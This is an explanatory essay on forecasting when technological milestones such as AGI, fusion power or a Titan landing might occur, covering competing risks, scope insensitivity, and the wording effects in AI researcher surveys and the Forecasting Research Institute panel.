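A much smaller population may also be more fragile. *With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023) warns that depopulation could expose humanity to extinction from a threat that a larger population would survive. Small societies have lost technology before, and Jones mentions two cases that the economist Michael Kremer discussed. In Tasmania, the stock of technology shrank over thousands of years, and on nearby Flinders Island the whole population died out. Kremer thought that such losses probably mattered little to the world as a whole.

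A *permanent halt* is any event after which nobody will ever reach the milestone, such as extinction or a ban that lasts for good. Call its annual chance q, and let h be the annual chance of the milestone while research continues. If both are small and constant, the probability that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(h+q)t). In all other cases one of them has come first, and the share in which it was the milestone is h/(h + q). The cumulative probability of the milestone is therefore

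h/(h + q) × (1 − e^(−(h+q)t))

Statisticians call this a *competing-risk* formula because each event can prevent the other. With the invented 10% chance per fifty years for the milestone and a 0.2% annual chance of a halt, the probability of reaching the milestone is 9.5% within fifty years and 29% within two hundred, compared with 10% and 34% if no halt were possible. The probability that it ever happens falls much more, from 100% to 51%, because the halt is almost as likely to come first.

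If the annual chance of a halt is 1% instead of the example's 0.2%, the two-hundred-year probability drops to 16%, and the probability never rises above 17%, however long the timespan. People disagree about these risks by much more than this factor of five. Clancy estimated that domain experts' forecasts in the existential risk tournament discussed earlier implied an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high as the forecasts of superforecasters, who were selected for accuracy in earlier tournaments. Dividing the example's 0.2% by 140 would remove nearly all of its effect and bring the two-hundred-year probability back to 34%.

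If research later resumes, a delay mostly lowers the probability for the earlier date, as in the earlier example of a 25-year postponement. Here, a 25-year pause would cut the fifty-year forecast from 10% to 5%, but the two-hundred-year forecast only from 34% to 31%. With a deadline of 2043, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reasonably count wars and pandemics as derailments, since even a ten-year delay might have pushed AI past that date.

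Ordinary delays may also be in the forecast already. The waiting times for past inventions include the wars and depressions that interrupted work on them, so a forecaster who starts from those times and then lowers the probability to allow for future wars is counting the effect of war twice. A permanent worldwide halt needs a separate allowance because it can't appear in any such record. After one, either nobody would be left to use the record or the forecast would be pointless.

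### When machines do the research

If AI systems could do the work of researchers, the amount of research would no longer depend on the number of people. Companies can build computers much faster than societies can raise and train scientists. A field with ten times today's effort could do thirty years' work in three, which is the basic argument for thinking that decades of progress could fit into a few years.

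This effect is weaker, but still present, when the possible difficulty spans many orders of magnitude. In the earlier project, with 50 units of work already done, ten more years at today's level of effort would give less than a 3% chance of success. Increasing effort a hundredfold would add 1,000 units over the same ten years and raise the chance to 44%, about seventeen times as high.

A single jump of this kind wouldn't necessarily lead to another. A speed-up sustains itself only if better technology produces enough extra research to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Jones's equation gives a rough test. If we replace the number of people with a number of automated researchers that rises in proportion to A, and set λ to 1, the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β). Growth then accelerates if β is below 1 and slows if β is above 1.

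With the economy-wide β of about 3, growth slows, which is the best evidence here against a self-sustaining speed-up. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues found that density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a β of only about 0.2. If the number of automated researchers depended only on chip density, the same equation would give accelerating growth.

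The answer therefore depends on what limits the number of automated researchers. They would need electricity, factories and laboratories as well as dense chips, and these other inputs improve at closer to the economy's usual pace. The β of 0.2 comes from a period when the chip industry could keep hiring more people from other industries. Neither number was estimated with machines doing the research, so a forecaster should be reluctant to give either possibility a probability near zero.

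Some work also takes time that faster thinking cannot shorten. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for physical tests, doing the rest instantly makes the project only ten times faster. A crewed expedition to Titan would still have to cross the solar system, and engineers would want to run its life-support system for years before trusting it. Mathematics has hardly any such waits, so the recent success of AI systems on Erdős problems is better evidence about future progress in mathematics than in spaceflight.

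The same caution applies when a company reports that AI does a certain share of its research. That share measures effort, and American research effort rose 23-fold without raising productivity growth. To tell whether progress has accelerated, a forecaster needs to measure results, preferably for the technology in the milestone.

Acceleration could also bring halts forward. If faster science doubles the annual chances of both the milestone and a permanent halt, the probability of eventually reaching the milestone stays at 51%, but whichever comes first arrives in half the time. Clancy describes an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner that faster growth may still be safer, because a richer society spends more on safety and so passes through the dangerous period sooner. In that case, h rises while q eventually falls, and the chance of ever reaching the milestone improves.

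### Combining the scenarios

A forecaster who can't tell whether research will speed up, continue or stop can make a forecast for each case and average them, weighting each by how likely she thinks that case is. All the inputs here are invented.

| Scenario | Weight | Within 50 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 25% | 80% | 95% |
| Present pace | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| Research halts | 15% | 2% | 3% |
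| Weighted average | | 26% | 45% |

The milestone's probability in the halted scenario isn't zero because it might happen before research stops. For fifty years, the average is 0.25 × 80% + 0.60 × 10% + 0.15 × 2%, or about 26%. The fast-progress scenario contributes 20 of those 26 percentage points, though the forecaster gives it only a 25% chance. If she had used just the most probable scenario, her estimates would have been 10% for fifty years and 34% for two hundred. Leaving out the other two scenarios would have caused a larger error at fifty years than at two hundred.

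The longer horizon makes the milestone 3.4 times as likely at the present pace, but only 1.7 times as likely in the weighted average, because much of the probability in that average falls in the years up to 2076. The next table varies the weight on fast progress and splits the rest between the other two scenarios in the same four-to-one ratio.

| Weight on fast progress | Within 50 years | Within 200 years | Ratio |
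|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 28% | 3.3 |
| 25% | 26% | 45% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 44% | 61% | 1.4 |
| 75% | 62% | 78% | 1.3 |

The gap in percentage points shrinks much less, from 19 to 16, because the probability under fast progress still rises by 15 points between the two dates. If the probabilities under fast progress were 95% and 99% instead, the gap in the bottom row would be only 8 points. Someone who is confident that an early acceleration will happen and would be enough for this milestone should therefore give similar probabilities for 2076 and 2226. She would be right to do so, even though it would look as if she had ignored the extra 150 years. This is why expert dates for artificial general intelligence matter when forecasting many other technologies.

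Fifty years without success would also lower the weight on fast progress from 25% to about 7%, because fast progress would have had only a 20% chance of missing the 2076 deadline. The weight on the present pace would rise to 73%, and the weight on the halt to 20%. The forecaster would then give the milestone about a 25% chance of happening in the following 150 years.

### Milestones that rise and fall together

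Now suppose she makes the same forecast for ten different milestones. The expected number reached by 2076 is 2.6 (ten times 26%), but the actual number is unlikely to be two or three. About eight will happen if progress is fast, about one if it continues at the present pace, and probably none if research halts.

If she treated the ten as independent, the chance that none happens by 2076 would be about 5%, rather than the 33% she gets when they share the same three scenarios. The chance that at least eight happen would be less than 0.1%, rather than 17%. With shared scenarios, learning that one had happened should raise her probability for any other from 26% to 63%, even if the two technologies have nothing in common, because it would be strong evidence that progress had been fast.

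Hanson points out that people who expect a big overall speed-up, but aren't sure when it will start, will give similar dates for very different achievements, all close to their guess for when it will start. To avoid this, he ran twenty Twitter polls in 2020 that asked how much the world economy would grow before each event, rather than in what year it would happen.

When converted to dates at a constant growth rate, the medians for four milestones still fell close together, between 2165 and 2181: reviving frozen people, creating "ems" (computer emulations of individual human brains), AI earning nine times as much as humans, and AI earning nine times as much as humans and ems together. Hanson considers the last obviously harder. Since the polls didn't ask for dates, an uncertain starting date can't easily explain the agreement. Perhaps the respondents thought that one advance would solve all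 four problems, or perhaps they didn't distinguish between them much. Each poll had only 95 to 175 responses, and the people who answer one economist's polls aren't a random sample.

Milestones can also share a prerequisite, even if progress doesn't speed up in general. Cheap, reliable life support would help with landings on both Titan and Mars, so a failure to develop it would lower both forecasts. Other milestones require a technology to outdo its competitors, and faster research might improve solar panels and batteries even more than fusion plants. A forecaster who has become more confident of fast progress should therefore raise her probability for the first sale of fusion power, but she may have to lower it for fusion supplying a tenth of the world's electricity.

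## Asking people for probabilities at several dates

Drawing these curves or weighing these scenarios requires probabilities, but people often give nearly the same probability whether the deadline is near or far. Psychologists call this *scope insensitivity*. Someone who gives a milestone a 30% chance within fifty years and 35% within two hundred may have a good reason, such as expecting an early breakthrough or none at all. She may also have ignored the extra 150 years. Whoever is asking can't tell which from the numbers alone, and has to find out how she reached them.

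### The Assad experiment

The best-known evidence comes from forecasts only months ahead. The research arm of the US intelligence community sponsored four tournaments in which thousands of people predicted political events. Each year, the top 2% of forecasters became "superforecasters" and worked together in teams (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017, *How generalizable is good judgment?*).

The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock used these forecasters to test whether people take the deadline into account. During the Syrian civil war, they asked one randomly chosen group how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime was to fall within three months, and another group how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

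If the chance of a collapse were the same in both three-month periods, a 40% chance over three months would compound to 64% over six, and a 15% chance would compound to 28%. Superforecasters' six-month estimates came within four percentage points of the compounded figure, while ordinary forecasters' estimates fell 23 points short.

Neither group had to believe that the chance was constant, so it is fairer to compare the chances their answers imply for the first and second three months. The ordinary forecasters' answers imply a 40% chance that the regime would fall in the first three months, but less than a 2% chance that it would fall in the next three if it survived that long. It is hard to believe that most of them expected this crisis to be settled so quickly, although a crisis can be. The superforecasters' answers imply a much smaller drop, from 15% to 11%. When refitted to give a 15%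 chance by three months, the earlier curve for an unknown constant rate gives 26% by six months, which implies a similarly small drop.

Nobody answered both questions, so seeing the two periods side by side can't explain why superforecasters gave different probabilities for them. Tetlock later recalled the periods as six and twelve months, but that wouldn't change the compounding figures, because the longer period would still be twice the shorter.

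The Assad question was an extreme case. In Mellers's other experiments of this kind, ordinary forecasters did give higher probabilities for longer periods, but the increase was too small. It is unclear why superforecasters did better. Mellers and colleagues describe them as more open-minded, intelligent and motivated than other forecasters, and superforecasters always worked in teams. Mellers and colleagues also count sensitivity to timespan among the skills that superforecasters acquired, which suggests that practice helps. But *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* covers hundreds of tournament questions whose answers arrived soon enough for forecasters to learn from them, which is impossible with forecasts for 2226.

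### Answering an easier question

In the seminar *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) blames *attribute substitution*, which means answering an easier question and using that answer for the harder one. To judge Assad's chances, a forecaster might weigh Assad's well-armed supporters and foreign allies against the defections from his army and the rebels' advances. If the two sides feel evenly balanced, she says about 50% without considering the deadline.

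Forecasters can take the same shortcut with questions about technology. The arguments for fusion include heavy private investment and a laboratory record well above breakeven, and the arguments against include the cost of a plant and competition from solar power. These arguments are much the same for 2076 and 2226, so a forecaster who only weighs them against each other will give both years much the same probability.

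Tetlock connects this mistake with another one. He imagines asking some people for the probability that a flood in North America will kill at least 1,000 people in the next thirty years, and asking others about a flood that does so after an earthquake makes a dam collapse. The dam flood can't be more likely, because it is one of the floods the general question covers. Tetlock says most people don't find this obvious, because the more detailed version makes a better story. Similarly, someone who has a vivid story about a Titan landing by 2076, such as a particular company's launch plans, may rate it as more likely than a landing by 2226.

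### Forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues' long-range study used forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers had to wait until 2022 to finish scoring them. The participants estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The researchers chose these topics because nuclear status and borders change slowly, which gave long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well.

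The instructions reminded people that a cumulative probability can't fall over time and asked them to judge how fast it would rise. The study could therefore show how people adjust for the timespan once someone has pointed it out, but unlike the Assad experiment, it couldn't show whether they notice it unprompted.

On average, forecasters raised their probability by 4 percentage points between five and ten years, and by another 8 points between ten and 25 years. So in general they didn't just repeat their first answer, as they would have if they had averaged the risk over the years.

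To compare compounding with adding, Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated each five-year answer to the later dates with both methods. In their example, a person answers 20% for five years, then 50% and 80% for the later dates. Compounding the 20% gives 36% and 67%, which differ from the person's later answers by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Adding gives 40% and 100%, an average difference of 15 points. Across the whole study, the average difference was about 8 points for compounding and 10 for adding.

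Compounding therefore described the answers slightly better. But the study didn't sort people by strategy, so it doesn't show how many compounded, added or averaged. Most of the answers couldn't have distinguished compounding from adding, because 65% of them were zero, which stays at zero under both methods. People also had to answer in steps of 10%, which hid small differences. A five-year answer of 10% compounds to 19% at 10 years and 41% at 25, while adding gives 20% and 50%, so only the 25-year figures differ after rounding.

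Most people whose five-year answer was 10% or more gave probabilities for later dates that were below those compounded from that answer. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that these people stayed too close to their first answer, and reject the alternative explanation that the real risk wasn't constant over this period.

Their own data on borders give some reason to doubt that. About 10% of the changes they asked about had happened within five years, 13% within ten and 23% within 25. Compounding the five-year figure would give 19% within ten years and 41% within 25. The least stable borders may have changed early, so a forecaster who couldn't identify them in advance would have been right to raise her probabilities more slowly than the rule implies.

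#### How accurate they were

Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table gives average scores, including those of an imaginary forecaster who always gives change a probability of zero.

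| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Everyone's errors grew with the horizon. Specialists in nuclear weapons did better than other forecasters at every horizon. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to events that happened and 9% to events that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands what makes borders change. This is mildly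 encouraging for technology forecasts, although whether a country declares itself a nuclear power is also a political decision.

They extend the trend in the errors and project that border forecasts would be no better than always answering 50% soon after the fifty-year mark, while nuclear forecasts would still be better than that after a hundred years. This is a long way to extend a curve based on three horizons. The study was also small and covered slow-moving topics in a fairly calm period.

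Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the best forecasters were better at both predicting events and adjusting for longer periods. The evidence for a link between the two skills is weak. The nuclear specialists' answers followed the compounding rule most closely, but across both topics, being a specialist made no statistically significant difference to how well the rule fitted. Consistent probabilities can also be inaccurate, because someone can start with a five-year figure that is far too high and compound it perfectly. Another person who starts too high may end up closer to the truth by raising her figure too little.

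#### Nuclear war within a century

In 1997, participants in the study also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Few other forecasts include both short-range and very long-range answers from the same people. The table compares the participants' average estimates with the probabilities calculated by applying the compounding rule to the ten-year figure.

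| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Their ten-year figure, compounded | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Their ten-year figure, compounded | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The other forecasters gave a ten-year risk more than twice as high as the specialists did, but almost the same hundred-year risk. The specialists' hundred-year average is what their ten-year figure implies if the annual chance stays constant. The other forecasters' average is 33 percentage points below what their own ten-year figure implies.

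This looks like scope insensitivity, but averaging could explain part of it. The other forecasters disagreed widely about the next ten years, and the average probability across high and low constant rates rises more slowly than under the compounding rule, as the unknown-rate curve did. The samples were also small, with 11 specialists and 23 others.

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists' lower ten-year and 25-year probabilities scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the specialists would have scored worse than the others if a nuclear war had broken out during those years. The 100-year forecasts can't be scored until 2097.

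### Asking for a year or for a probability

Suppose one person asks a forecaster how likely a landing on Titan is by 2076, and another asks her for the year by which a landing has a 50% chance of having happened. If she has a single curve of probability over time in mind, both answers should lie on it, but surveys of AI researchers suggest that the two answers often don't fit together.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers several times. The 2,778 respondents had all recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research. For each milestone, half of them gave the probability that it would be feasible within each of three fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until its probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The survey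 randomly assigned each respondent one of these wordings and used it throughout.

One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was "full automation of labor", when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both questions asked about feasibility, not adoption. Adamczewski (2024) reports the median answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

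| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Researchers asked to name a year typically expected a 50% chance of automating all tasks within 20 years. Those asked to name a probability typically gave 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap after fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers. The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years when people named years and after 34 when they named probabilities.

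The difference is just as clear for a single job. When respondents estimated the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When they named the year by which that chance would reach 50%, about 85% of them chose 2043 or earlier.

People who aren't AI researchers show the effect too. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that in 2016, workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, gave later forecasts when asked for the probability for a fixed year. AI Impacts doesn't know which wording is more reliable and hasn't seen the effect in forecasts on other topics.

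The wording that asks for years doesn't work for someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a milestone will never happen, because there is no year by which she can give it a 90% chance. She has to invent a date, enter a huge number or leave the question blank. Some respondents did enter huge numbers, so the average answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70. The wording that asks for probabilities lets people express that doubt, but the dates on the form may influence their answers. Someone who sees only 10, 20 and 50 years may assume that these are the sensible dates to consider, and spread her probabilities to fit them.

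AI has advanced quickly since 2023, so these dates are a poor guide to what researchers expect now. But the wordings were assigned at random, so the difference in answers between them is still good evidence about how people answer such questions.

Asking one person for both forms would reveal the conflict in their views. To continue the invented example, suppose the forecaster gives a Titan landing a 15% chance within fifty years, and later says the chance will reach 50% in 120 years. With a constant annual chance, 15% within fifty years puts the median date 213 years away, while a median of 120 years implies 25% within fifty years. She can keep both answers if she expects the annual chance to rise, but otherwise she has to change at least one.

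### All tasks or all occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. In the combined forecasts of Grace and colleagues, which give both wordings equal weight, the chance that machines can do every task reaches 50% in 2047, but the chance that they can do every occupation doesn't reach 50% until 2116. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than sixty years.

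This is odd, because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation, or be very close. The gap is like giving an earlier date for fusion supplying a tenth of the world's electricity than for the first sale of fusion electricity.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point out that the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. A forecaster who expects wars or bans should therefore give a later date for occupations. But on average, respondents gave a 35% chance of full automation within twenty years for tasks and 12% for occupations. For disruption to explain the whole difference, they would have had to see about a 65% chance of a disruption severe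 enough to prevent full automation in that time.

The earlier questions may also have contributed. Respondents who were asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a difficult case may have made the whole goal seem further away. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

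People who quote only the survey's date for tasks, or only its date for occupations, give a misleading picture of the survey. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited it. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. Since thinking about a hard case may change a forecaster's answer, the forecaster should see the same definition and examples for 2076 and 2226.

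### Checking what the answers imply

The following procedure is for someone who is asking one forecaster about one milestone.

1. Write down the definition of the milestone and any conditions, such as whether research continues without interruption, and keep them the same for every date.
2. Ask for the probability that the milestone ever happens.
3. Ask for the cumulative probability at several dates, for example 25, 50, 100 and 200 years from now, and then for the median date.
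4. Work out the annual chance that the answers imply for each interval.
5. Wherever the annual chance rises or falls sharply, ask what the forecaster expects to change.
6. Let her revise any of the answers, including the earliest one.

Asking separately whether the milestone will ever happen also solves the problem with the 90% question. Tetlock and colleagues recommend asking whether an event will ever happen and, if so, by what date it will be 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% likely to have happened. The dates apply only if the event happens, so a forecaster who doubts that it is possible can still give them. Forecasters still answer in years, and asking for years produced earlier forecasts in the AI surveys, so the results are worth checking against direct probabilities for fixed dates.

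All the answers should be numbers. Mellers and colleagues mention research in which people took a "good chance" of having cancer to mean a higher probability than a "good chance" of rain. Someone who calls a milestone "unlikely" by 2076 and "likely" by 2226 might not mean the same thing by those words as the person asking.

To calculate the annual chance, let F(a) be the cumulative probability after a years and F(b) the cumulative probability after b years. The constant annual chance that would take the forecast from one to the other is

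1 − ((1 − F(b)) / (1 − F(a)))^(1/(b − a))

The fraction is the probability that the milestone doesn't happen during the interval, given that it hasn't happened before then, and the exponent converts this to an equal probability for each year. Clancy used the same kind of conversion on the forecasts of engineered pandemics.

### A forecast of 30% and 35%

For the forecaster who gives 30% within fifty years and 35% within two hundred, the annual chance over the first fifty years is 1 − 0.7^(1/50), or 0.71%. Over the next 150 years, the probability that the milestone still hasn't happened falls from 70% to 65%, so the annual chance is 1 − (0.65/0.70)^(1/150), or 0.05%, about a fourteenth of the earlier rate.

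The table keeps the 30% and shows what other answers for two hundred years would imply. These are invented figures, like the forecast itself.

| Answer for 200 years | Chance in years 51–200, if it hasn't happened before | Annual chance in those years | Compared with the first fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0% | falls to nothing |
| 35% | 7% | 0.05% | falls about fourteenfold |
| 50% | 29% | 0.22% | falls about threefold |
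| 76% | 66% | 0.71% | stays the same |
| 90% | 86% | 1.29% | nearly doubles |

Few people can say whether an annual chance of 0.05% sounds right, so it helps to restate it over a longer period. An interviewer might ask the forecaster: "Suppose it is 2076 and nobody has reached the milestone. How likely is it in the following 150 years?" Her figures imply 7%. If she agrees with that, her original figures may reflect what she believes. If she answers 40%, her figure for two hundred years should be 30% plus 40% of the remaining 70%, or 58%, and she has to decide which answer she believes.

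She might defend the 35% by saying that the milestone is probably impossible, but this works only if she is also confident about the timing. If she gives it no chance of happening after 2226, her eventual probability is 35%, and 30 of those percentage points fall in the first fifty years. She must then believe that if the milestone ever happens, it is about 86% likely to happen by 2076. Expecting rapid progress soon could justify that, as could any of the other reasons for a flat curve discussed earlier, but the milestone's apparent difficulty could not, because difficulty should also make a long wait more likely.

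An answer of 90% for two hundred years would need a reason too, because the annual chance would nearly double.

#### Small differences

The fourteenfold fall is only a rough estimate. If she rounded both answers to the nearest 5%, she might have meant 27.5% and 37.5%, and the annual chance would fall by a factor of only about 6.5. She might also have meant the same figure both times, which would make the annual chance after fifty years zero. Asking for answers to the nearest percentage point helps a little, but few people's beliefs about 2226 are that precise.

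People also give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Mellers and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 doctors estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates for the same case differed by up to 10 percentage points 62% of the time, by 11 to 20 points 25% of the time, and by more than 20 points 13% of the time. If forecasts of technology are equally variable, a five-point gap between someone's probabilities for fifty and two hundred years might not reflect any belief about the timespan. Asking the same person again a week later, without showing them their earlier answers, would give some idea of how stable those answers are.

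Intermediate dates can reveal changes that the first and last dates hide. The nuclear specialists' averages imply an annual chance of about 0.5% for the first ten years, 0.4% for years 11 to 25, 0.9% for years 26 to 50 and 0.3% after that. Their ten-year average and their 40% average for a century, taken alone, might suggest a constant annual chance. Somebody should have asked them why the risk would double around 2022 and then fall by more than half. They may have had a reason or may just have been choosing among answers in steps of 10%.

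The wording of the question can also change whether the annual chance rises or falls over time. When respondents had to name years, the median answers about automating all tasks imply an annual chance that rises from 2% to 4% and then 5%. When respondents had to name probabilities, the implied chance rises from 1% to 2.5% and then falls to 1.7%. These are medians from different questions, so they may not match anyone's actual curve, but an analyst with only one set of answers could easily have invented an explanation for its shape.

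#### Combining several people's answers

Averaging reduces some of this noise. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, combining many people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years, the longest horizon they could score. The annual-chance check is still worth doing on each person's answers before averaging, since averaging can flatten the curve.

The choice between mean and median matters more as the horizon grows. In Adamczewski's analysis, the mean probability of being able to automate all occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents expected a very long wait, which keeps the mean low for centuries. The median starts below the mean but is above it by 2200. Both figures depend heavily on the fitted curves, since nobody was asked to give a probability for a date more than fifty years away.

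For 2080 and 2100, he found one large group of forecasts near zero and another near 100%. A mean of about 50% would be close to hardly any of those forecasts. When forecasts split this way, it is more useful to report both groups and ask the researchers what they disagree about.

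## Comparing published forecasts with different horizons

Published forecasts rarely share a deadline. One survey might report a median date of 2050 and another a 75% chance by 2100, and it isn't obvious which implies faster progress. To compare them, a reader has to remove any conditions on the forecasts, check that they concern the same milestone, and convert them to annual probabilities.

### Removing a condition

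In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, when more than half of the panel's members would agree that AGI exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

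The experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050, assuming the panel agrees before 2100. They consider that agreement 80% likely, so the probability by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The table's figures for the other dates are calculated the same way.

| Date | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Cumulative probability | Annual chance since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.7% |
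| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% |

The figures for 2050 and 2100 alone imply an annual chance of about 2.1% before 2050 and 2.2% after it, which is close to constant. With the other two dates included, the annual chance rises slightly in the middle of the century. The curve reaches 50% in about 2057, so removing the condition moves the median date seven years later.

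On this curve, the probability is about 68% by 2076. The probability by 2226 is much less clear, because the remaining 20% covers both agreement after 2100 and no agreement ever. It stays at 80% if all of that remainder means "never", and reaches 98% if the annual chance stays at 2%.

The 40% is only approximate, because the median of several products isn't usually the product of the medians. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 50%, 80% and 95% that the event happens before 2100, and 30%, 50% and 90% that it happens by 2050 if it happens before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But depending on which expert gave which pair of answers, the median of their own probabilities for 2050 could be as low as 25% or as high as 47.5%. Calculating the exact figure would require the individual responses.

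A median can also hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in its experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel's next survey needs the same correction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Experts think that if such an event happens by then, it has an even chance of happening by 2035. The probability by 2035 is therefore about 31%, and the annual chance is close to 4% both before and after that date.

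### Conditions without a probability

Some conditions are harder to remove. In the same survey, the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists answered for three deadlines, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. The table gives the experts' median answers and the annual chances they imply.

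| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Annual chance, 2031–2050 | Annual chance, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

In every scenario, moving the deadline from 2050 to 2100 roughly triples the horizon but only doubles the probability. The experts' answers therefore imply that the annual chance falls by about half after 2050.

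To combine the two rows into one forecast, a reader would need to know how likely each scenario is and how high the risk would be under moderate progress. If that risk is between the other two, the overall probability by 2100 is between 2% and 10%, but the table doesn't contain enough information to narrow that range.

In the panel's first survey, in 2025, panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030. These estimates shouldn't be used as the weight, because they aren't probabilities that the scenarios will happen. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that she has a 55% chance of winning. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, an essay on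 the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the institute hadn't asked for that probability.

The difference could be large. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has only a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. On average, she should then expect 22.5% of the panel to choose it, more than double her probability. (Her figures are invented.)

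The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The essay also objects to the scenarios. Even in the slowest one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. No scenario described AI stagnating, and calling this one "slow" might have made faster progress seem normal. One of the report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The same author accepted that the report should have mentioned the "best match" wording.

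That reply explains which scenario a pessimist should have picked, but it doesn't show that the scenarios offered had no effect on the answers. To find out whether they did, the institute would have to give different panelists different sets of scenarios. The criticism doesn't apply directly to the 80% forecast for AGI, because the institute asked for a probability there. It matters more for the catastrophe forecasts, which use similar slow and rapid scenarios and don't show how high experts think the risk would be if AI stopped improving.

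### Checking that the event is the same

For its AGI question, the institute specified a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system can cost up to five times as much as human labour. A footnote to the same article describes a different system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This second system has to beat stronger performers, but it could do the vast majority of tasks and still be unable to do some occupations.

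The 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts used a more demanding definition, under which machines had to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. Yet its combined forecast reached 50% in 2047, about ten years earlier than LEAP's once the condition is removed. The researchers may have been more optimistic than LEAP's experts, or the gap may come from differences in how each group had to answer. The two dates don't show which explanation is right, nor do they show that machines will master physical work first.

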